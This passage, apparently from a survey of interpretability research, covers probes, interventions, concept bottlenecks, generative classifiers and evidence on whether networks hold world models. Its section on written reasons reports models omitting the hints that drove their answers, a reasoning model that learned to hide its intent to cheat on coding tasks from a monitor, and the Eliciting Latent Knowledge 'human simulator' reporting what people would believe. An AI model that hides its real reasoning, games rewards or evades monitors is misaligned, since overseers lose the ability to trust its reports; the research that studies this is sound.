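If changing some hidden numbers changes the output, then the output depends on those numbers, at least at the values the researcher gave them. Correctly predicting the change is evidence that the output also depends on the property those numbers are supposed to represent, and a more specific prediction is stronger evidence. Zhang shifted a game simulator's hidden numbers along the direction that a probe had found for the ball, and larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. But large shifts in many other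 directions would probably also change the predictions more than small ones, so the result doesn't show that the simulator moved the ball. Zhang describes the method as coarse. In the Othello experiments, the researchers predicted exactly which moves would become legal, and random damage would hardly ever produce that set of moves.

The main danger is that an intervention may give the hidden numbers a combination of values that no real input produces. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that both are +1 for a picture with a smile and −1 for one without. The output is h₁ − h₂, so it is 0 for every picture. If a researcher changes h₁ from −1 to +1 and leaves h₂ at −1, which no picture could do, the output becomes 2, and this makes it look as if the network uses the smile.

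A common precaution is to copy numbers from another real input instead of inventing them. This keeps each number within its normal range, but copying h₁ from a smiling picture into an unsmiling one still produces the same impossible pair.

Researchers can also check how much a removal damages the network. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the network still answered only "True" or "False" after every removal. They also found that removing the shared features changed more answers than removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction, even though the shared features made up 5.7% of the hidden layer's size and those 16 made up 13.9%. The amount removed therefore can't explain the difference. For BERT, the random removals serve the same purpose.

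An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If two parts of a layer hold the same information, the network can still use one after the other is removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes until the probes found nothing more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Later layers may also restore what a researcher removed from an earlier one. In Nanda and colleagues' work on Othello, the predictions followed the altered board only after the researchers changed enough layers.

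Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their network simulates two objects that move and collide, and represents them with 192 hidden numbers. The researchers changed these numbers once to represent a different velocity for one object, then ran the network for 12 steps without correction. To pass, the simulated future had to match what real physics would give, and the change had to do better than random changes and changes meant for another target.

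Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity, but edits to its velocity passed, even when the researchers restricted those edits to four directions in the hidden layer. The effect of an edit quickly spread to the rest of the layer, so the network may use more than four numbers to represent motion.

### Comparing distances with human judgements

Probes and interventions deal with one property at a time. Another approach is to look at how a network arranges everything it represents and compare that arrangement with human judgements. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) summarises a large study of this kind that Google DeepMind published in November 2025.

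In the odd-one-out task from psychology, people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. For a network, researchers calculate how similar its representations of the three pictures are, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining picture as its choice. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most of the vision networks chose the cat, apparently because the fox and starfish pictures were similar in background colour and texture.

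For *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the paper behind that summary, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected people's judgements of three kinds of picture triplet. Some triplets came from very different categories, some came from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and a third from another. The table shows how often networks agreed with the majority of people, before and after retraining, and how well people agreed with one another. Random choices would agree a third of the time.

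| Pictures | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the networks were good at the boundaries between categories, which is close to the labelling task many of them had learned. They were much worse at broad relations, and one did little better than chance. That network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because the network could label a lizard correctly without representing it as closer to a dog than to a leaf. Two multimodal language models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

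To change the arrangement, the researchers first used a data set of human odd-one-out choices to fit a small adapter to one vision network's representations. They used the adapted network to generate millions of similar choices for a much larger set of images, then trained other networks on those choices. In the retrained networks, lizards lay closer to other animals. The networks also became better at learning a category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons, and more accurate on photographs chosen to mislead classifiers. Their uncertainty became more human too. On broad categories, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

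These improvements suggest that the arrangement of a hidden layer affects what a network can learn next, but they are weaker evidence about what the original networks lacked. The adapter only applied a linear transformation and added a constant, and this raised agreement on the original human data set to 61.7%, when the highest achievable score was about 67%. Much of the information behind the human judgements must already have been in the representations, in a form that a linear probe could extract but that plain distances did not show.

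Distances in a hidden layer can also change while the classifier's outputs stay the same. If we multiply one hidden number by ten and divide the head's weights for that number by ten, every logit stays the same, but a different picture may become the odd one out.

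## The view that the model should be made to output more

Probes, decoders and interventions are used to recover intermediate information that a network was not trained to output. Some researchers would rather change the training so that the network also outputs intermediate steps that a person can check. For example, if the network outputs a map of where it found fluid in the retina along with the label "urgent", a doctor can compare the map with the scan instead of having to accept or ignore the label alone.

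One argument for making a model output more is that a network may not represent the world in its users' terms unless it is trained to. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used linear probes to read attributes such as wing colour from an ordinary bird classifier, and the probes got about 9% of them wrong. Networks trained to report the same attributes got about 3% wrong.

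The main objection is that the network's answer may not depend on the additional output. The network could produce a sensible map or critique and still compute its answer from something else. How likely this is depends largely on whether the network has another route from the input to the answer.

### A tissue map before a diagnosis

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for analysing optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light. One network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes covering normal anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. A second network receives only the resulting tissue map and recommends one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only.

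People outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans to train the first network, usually in about three of a scan's 128 slices. The second network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans for which the right referral was known. On 997 new patients, the system's referral was wrong 5.5% of the time. The two best retina specialists, given only the same scans, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time. A network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so producing the map did not reduce accuracy, though it required people to outline tissues.

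The map was useful when the researchers tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate rose to 46.6%, and the maps showed that this was because the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina. The researchers retrained that network with 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and left the second network alone. The system then made 4 mistakes in 116 cases, or 3.4%. The test was small, but the drop is so large that what the second network had learned about disease must have carried over to the new machine.

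A later system of the same kind, *iERM*, grades the severity of epiretinal membrane, a layer of scar-like tissue on the retina. It was more accurate than an ordinary classifier, including on two data sets from outside the original collection.

The objection that the report may not be what produces the answer is weaker here than for other designs. The second network never receives the scan, so a scanner's characteristic brightness can affect the referral only by changing the map. The first network learned only from hand-drawn outlines, so its training did not reward encoding hidden clues to the diagnosis in the map. The second network could still rely on something odd, such as a mistake that the first network tends to make with one disease. The map can also leave out information needed for a diagnosis because it has only one label for each point. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that this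 may rule out some other clinical uses.

### Naming the parts of a bird

A concept bottleneck model outputs scores for named concepts instead of a map. An encoder g computes these scores from the input x, and a head f computes the label from the scores, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues tested this on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape.

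Suppose the head classifies a bird as either a black-billed or a yellow-billed cuckoo. The concept "black bill" adds three times its score to the first logit, "yellow bill" adds three times its score to the second, and the other concepts together add 2 to each. In a shaded photograph of a yellow-billed cuckoo, the encoder gives "black bill" a score of 0.9 and "yellow bill" a score of 0.1. The logits are then 4.7 and 2.3, and the network gives the wrong species a probability of 0.92. A birdwatcher who looks at the bill can change the two scores to 0 and 1. The logits become 2 and 5, and the right species gets a probability of 0.95, although nobody has entered the species itself.

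There are three common ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the head learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an encoder that has already been trained. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

L_label + λ L_concept

where the two terms penalise wrong labels and wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues compared these with an ordinary network, both on the birds and on knee X-rays that doctors had graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

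| Training | Wrong species | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Reporting concepts made the bird classifier less accurate but did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues paired each species with one kind of background in training and shuffled the pairs for the test, the ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. They attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept, which makes the background a poor guide to which concepts are present.

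One of their X-ray networks got slightly worse when they replaced all its predicted concept scores with the true values. They had trained it jointly with a very small λ, and its head had evidently learned to use the scores for something other than their stated meaning.

### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

A score between 0 and 1 can hold more information than the yes or no it is supposed to represent. If the encoder gives "black bill" a score of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, both scores mean "yes" to a person, but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

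Leakage can even make useless concepts look useful. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a bottleneck model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contain no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both is always "no", so the concepts carry no information about the label. But some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so their scores differ slightly, and the head can learn to use those differences to predict the label.

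Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a leakage score for concept i as

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the network's score, cᵢ is the true concept and y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the digit example, I(cᵢ; y) is zero, so anything the score reveals about odd and even counts as leakage. A second measure applies the same idea to what concepts reveal about one another.

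Accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on an artificial task, and both predicted about 99% of the concepts and labels correctly. When they then gave each head the true concepts, one was as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, and the other fell 30 percentage points short. The correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight data sets.

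The bird benchmark has a serious problem of this kind. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on the attributes that human annotators had marked for each photograph. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas published concept models exceed 70%. Only one person marked each photograph, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% is not a strict limit. Even so, most of the published models' accuracy probably comes from something other than the concepts people marked.

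Part of the explanation is that some designs base their predictions on more than the concept scores. Concept embedding models also attach a vector to each concept, and the head uses both the vectors and the scores. In the audit, one such model was 76.9% accurate, but a linear probe recovered the species from its scores alone only 69.7% of the time. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described, the concept's score fell by just 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A person watching the scores would therefore have missed most of the blurring's effect.

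### Hard concepts, edited scores and partial corrections

The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each score to yes or no before the head receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. A soft bottleneck was highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. Rounding brought its accuracy down to about 0.5, as expected with unrelated concepts.

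*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which the researchers shuffled the concept labels before training. Hard bottlenecks stayed at or near chance accuracy. A "label-free" bottleneck, which needs no human concept labels and passes continuous scores to its head, was almost as accurate as before. Its accuracy therefore cannot have depended on what the concepts meant. Giving each network the true concepts made the hard bottleneck more accurate and the label-free one much less accurate.

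But rounding does not solve the problem on CUB. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding an ordinary bottleneck's scores lowered the species accuracy recoverable from them only from 69.0% to 68.5%. This is because Koh and colleagues had replaced the annotations of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same list of concepts, including those for parts that are out of view. A network can therefore recognise the species first and then report its list. These lists agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time, yet the networks match the lists about 95% of the time.

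A leakage score may not detect this, because it compares the network's concepts with labels that already reveal the species. Saralajew and colleagues instead limited how much of the photograph the encoder could use for each concept score. When it could use the whole photograph, a probe recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. The restriction also raised the concept error rate from 4.2% to 9.6%. Even the restricted network often scored concepts about the body, wings or tail from a patch of the head, since the head is a good clue to the species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs made this less common.

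A low leakage score can also result from a flaw in the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in a design called ECBM, which scored 0.0017 compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. ECBM predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores did not need to carry hidden information.

Changing the concepts and watching the label is therefore useful too. Most such tests correct every concept, but a busy doctor might correct only two or three. A head that has learned to expect certain mistakes together may do worse when someone fixes only one of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied bird classifiers with 50 concepts and an extra channel for other information. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the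 average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the right labels.

They had already trained these networks to do well once all the concepts were correct. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. They then added a training penalty of

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

averaged over randomly chosen sets of earlier corrections. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. The harm was usually small. The largest rise in loss averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it, so the 91.2% makes the problem sound worse than it was.

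There is more to gain from leakage and extra channels when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect missing concepts. Its example is someone who thinks the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, the distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both. The contradiction points to a third concept, depth. To find such contradictions in a network, the method compares the network's named concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder, giving more weight to directions that affect the answer. In simulations, this weighted comparison distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, but an unweighted comparison did not.

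### Choosing the class that makes the input most probable

A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like and then asks which class best accounts for the input it has received. It estimates p(x | y), the probability of input x given class y, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

where p(y) is how common the class is and the sum runs over all classes y′. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x) directly, so it can stop learning about the input once it has found a feature that predicts the label. A generative one has to account for the whole input.

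Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models for images. These networks learn to remove noise from a picture, here with the class as an extra input. To classify a picture, the program adds random noise to it, has the network predict that noise under each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. For text, they used small language models that receive the class as the first token, and chose the class under which the rest of the text was most probable.

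The table compares them with ordinary classifiers. "Shifted" means the group of examples on which the classifier does worst, data from a new source, or both.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, usual data | Generative, usual data | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
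| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on shifted data in all five cases, without anyone specifying which shortcut to avoid. On unshifted data, they did almost 11 points worse on CivilComments but better on three of the other benchmarks. They also need at least one run of the network per class, which would be slow with a thousand classes.

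These results are good evidence that the approach helps, but how much it helps is less certain. On CelebA, a simple method that balances the classes reached 68.9%, only half a point lower. All the networks started from random weights, which may be why ordinary training did so much worse on Waterbirds here than in the test of UNBOX. The image classifiers differed in both architecture and what they learned to predict, so the table alone can't separate the two effects.

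The extra output is easiest to use with text. For two equally common classes, the logarithm of the odds between them is a sum with one term per token:

Σ log [p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, y₁) / p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, y₂)]

Each term is exactly what its token added to the decision, so no separate attribution method or baseline is needed. However, a term doesn't show why the network assigned the token a higher probability under one class. If the total probability of the input is low under every class, the input is probably unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier's probabilities may not show this.

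A classifier that models every feature may still base its label on the wrong one. In HappyFaces, a generative classifier would learn that happy pictures contain both a smile and the word HAPPY. If it is then given a smiling face marked SAD, and the smile is 100 times as probable under "happy" while the word is 10,000 times as probable under "sad", the word outweighs the smile by a factor of 100. Li and colleagues expect generative classifiers to favour the features that agree with the label most consistently. This helps on Waterbirds, where the bird always matches the label but the background sometimes doesn't. It cannot help when two cues agree in every training example.

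### Reward models that write a critique first

A reward model returns only a number, so someone who sees a low score cannot tell whether the answer was false, rude or too short. In 2024 Zachary Ankner and colleagues introduced "Critique-out-Loud" reward models, which first write a critique of the answer. A small head then computes the score from the model's representation of the prompt, answer and critique together.

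Here the richer output improved accuracy. On RewardBench, a standard set of paired answers, the critique-writing models picked the better answer more often than ordinary reward models built from the same Llama 3 language models, by 4.65 percentage points for the small version and 5.84 for the large one. They also need more computation, because they write a passage of text for every score. In 2025 several groups, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, went further and used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason in writing before they give a verdict.

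A critique can reveal a bad standard, such as when a judge praises an answer as thorough but the answer is merely long. But the scoring head has access to the answer as well as the critique, so the judge can write about accuracy and still score by length. Training that rewards a judge only for choosing the right answer does not require its stated reasons to be the real ones.

We could test whether the score depends on the critique by editing the critique. If someone replaces "the calculation is wrong" with "the calculation is right" and the score hardly changes, the score didn't depend much on that criticism. A large change would show that the critique affects the score, but the critique could still leave out other things that affect it.

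### Written reasons that leave out the cause

The best evidence on whether a model's written reasons are the real ones comes from question-answering language models, not reward models. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models several worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

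Models trained to reason at length did better but still left out a great deal. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The hint was the only difference between the two versions of a question, so it very probably caused the switch.

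This experiment tests the explanation itself. The researchers introduced the cause, so they can check whether it appears in the model's explanation. As with other designed tests, the limit is that someone must choose the hint, and explanations that include professors' notes may omit other causes.

Another kind of test changes the reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. The answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others, so how much it depended on the written steps varied by task.

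That difference supports the best defence of written reasoning. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but for a long calculation it may need the text as working memory. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models find it much harder to hide what they are doing when the task requires them to reason in writing. If this is right, a judge's critique is more trustworthy when the judge has to work through a difficult proof than when it explains why it prefers one poem to another, because it could have formed that preference before writing anything.

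Training a model not to give bad reasons can teach it to hide them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model could often read a reasoning model's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the reasoning model for revealing an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

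### A reporter that learns what people would believe

We could train a network to answer questions about what it knows by rewarding the answers that people judge correct. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, describes the difficulty with this approach. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after each possible action. Another part, the reporter, receives the predictor's hidden layers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

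People can label the answers in simple cases, where the camera gives a true picture. At least two kinds of reporter would answer those cases perfectly.

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and says that.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft, because predicting the image requires information about the picture. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Training does not favour the direct translator, since the two agree on every example that people can label correctly. If people label some examples wrongly because the camera misled them, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces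 their mistakes.

The bird benchmark contains a harmless version of this. Training rewarded the networks for matching each species' list of concepts, so they learned to predict the list, including concepts not visible in the photograph.

Hard concepts and leakage scores can't distinguish the two reporters, because both can answer with a plain yes or no without encoding extra information in it. Editing the report doesn't help either, because it tests whether the report affects a later decision, not whether the report matches the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, on the theory that simulating a person takes more work than reading off a fact. They also described a case in which each proposal could fail. For example, a simple predictor of human beliefs might be easier to learn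 than a translation from a very unfamiliar representation of the world.

Their standard was strict because they wanted a method that would work in the worst case. Experiments on real networks have been more encouraging. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on prompts without Bob could often recover the right answer from the middle layers when the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between prompts with and without Bob, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe.

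Extracting hidden information from these models was easier than extracting it from the predictor in the vault. The models had learned to answer correctly in one context and incorrectly in another, so the researchers could train the probe on correct answers and check its results against a known truth. The problem is harder for activation oracles and other decoders that describe hidden layers in words whenever their training answers come from what a person or another model could infer from the text.

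## The view that there is often no world model to find

The vault puzzle assumes that the predictor represents the diamond. Some researchers doubt that many networks contain such representations. A network could predict the camera's images without representing the diamond or the thief in its hidden layers. It could rely instead on many small regularities, such as how reflections usually move, and a reporter would then have nothing to translate.

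Training rewards a classifier only for its labels, and many weak cues together can produce accurate ones. Suppose that a picture contains 101 independent cues, each of which points to the right one of two classes 60% of the time. A majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time, although no single cue identifies the object. Cues in real pictures overlap, so a network needs more of them, but photographs contain many. A probe trained to detect "dog" in such a network will succeed because the vote total tracks whether a dog is present, even though the network has only that total and no concept of dogs.

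### Classifying images from small patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks that have to work this way. Their BagNets, described in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), are versions of ResNet-50 with many of the 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer responds only to a small square patch of the image. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every class. The logit for each class is its average score over all patches. An average doesn't depend on order, so the network cannot use the arrangement of the patches.

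The images were 224 pixels wide. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right class was among the network's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With patches 17 pixels wide, this fell to 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

Each logit is an average over image patches, so anyone can see exactly which patches produced it. Fingers in front of a greenish background were strong evidence for a tench, a large fish that anglers hold up for the camera. Text was strong evidence for a book jacket, so the network also detected book jackets on T-shirts and websites. A picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

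A high score on ImageNet is therefore no evidence that a network represents whole objects. To test whether ordinary networks work like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge hid several patches of an image at once and checked whether the effect on the logit equalled the sum of the effects of hiding each patch alone, as it must in a BagNet if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, an older network, the two were nearly equal for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more.

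The networks relied on similar parts of the image. When the researchers hid the 100 small squares that a BagNet scored highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.29. Hiding the squares chosen by integrated gradients, which uses ResNet-50's weights, lowered it only to 0.49.

### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also learn from patterns too faint for people to notice. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful, but small changes can remove or reverse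 its agreement with the label.

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, they proceeded as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Give each training image a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every "dog" into "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly so that the network assigns the image to its new class.
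4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

To a person, the images in step 4 look almost the same as the originals and have the wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy in step 5 and results for a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
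|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy but the best evidence that the network uses the faint patterns. With random labels, the changes in step 3 might add a weak trace of the new class's visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. With the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible features would call real dogs cats, so correct answers must come from the faint patterns.

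These patterns are regularities in the photographs, so a network that uses them isn't malfunctioning, but it would be odd to call them a model of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that using priors to make explanations look natural hides such features, even though the network depends on them.

Later work has questioned how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use these features directly and are only blind spots of a particular set of weights, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the features are real, since a network should be able to learn good representations from real features alone. Neither objection overturns the result in the table that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from training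 images whose visible content does not match their labels.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also give perfect outputs while its hidden layers are disorganized. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network uses several unconnected mechanisms for a single concept, each in different circumstances. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

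The main example is a tiny network that produces one picture. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. If two such networks produce the same picture, no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 images and a program bred new variants from the networks that generated them. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

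A hidden unit also has one value for each pixel, so the researchers could display every unit as a picture. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to its outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The networks differed in the same way when many weights were changed together in random directions, so the difference wasn't due to the choice of weights.

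Kumar and colleagues argue that this matters because a network learns by changing its weights. A fractured network would have to learn a new facial expression separately for each side of the face, while one that computes both sides with a single mechanism could learn it once.

The comparison rather favours the bred network, though. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated variants over many generations, which favoured networks in which small changes gave sensible pictures. The trained network only had to match one picture. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always has this result. Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that training for accuracy alone produces fractured representations, but offers no experiments.

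The evidence from large models is thin. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times for chickens, ducks and geese. Separate counting mechanisms could explain this, but so could one unreliable mechanism. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become harder to find in larger models, but reply that a fractured network can still get everything right, as in the skull example.

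### Taxi routes through impossible streets

Sequence models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model's behaviour with a known world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, then the compass direction of each move between intersections. The real map has 4,580 intersections.

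A model trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all the next turns it predicted were legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. A linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

However, legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

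They therefore designed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two routes lead to different situations, and the model should allow a continuation that is possible in only one of them just in that situation. A model with the true map would score 1 on both tests. They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones.

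| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when half the turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 97% |

Replacing even 1% of turns cut the share of the first model's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. The second model did much better, but half the time it still treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

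When the researchers drew a map to fit the second model's routes, they got streets that crossed over other streets and streets labelled "northwest" that ran east. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the impossible streets.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

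In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested models by giving them a little new data to learn from. They reasoned that a model that has learned the laws of a world should use those laws to generalise from the new data.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The right formula is Newton's, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and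 velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

Taking the strange formulas literally would be a mistake, because a program that must fit a formula to poor predictions will also fit their errors. The failure to find any consistent law is a more reliable result.

### Local rules in game models

The same study included Othello, where earlier experiments had found a representation of the board that a network uses to choose its moves. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board position and fine-tuned networks on a small sample of these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and one without pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained network was also worse at giving different answers for different positions, so pretraining on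 Othello had not helped.

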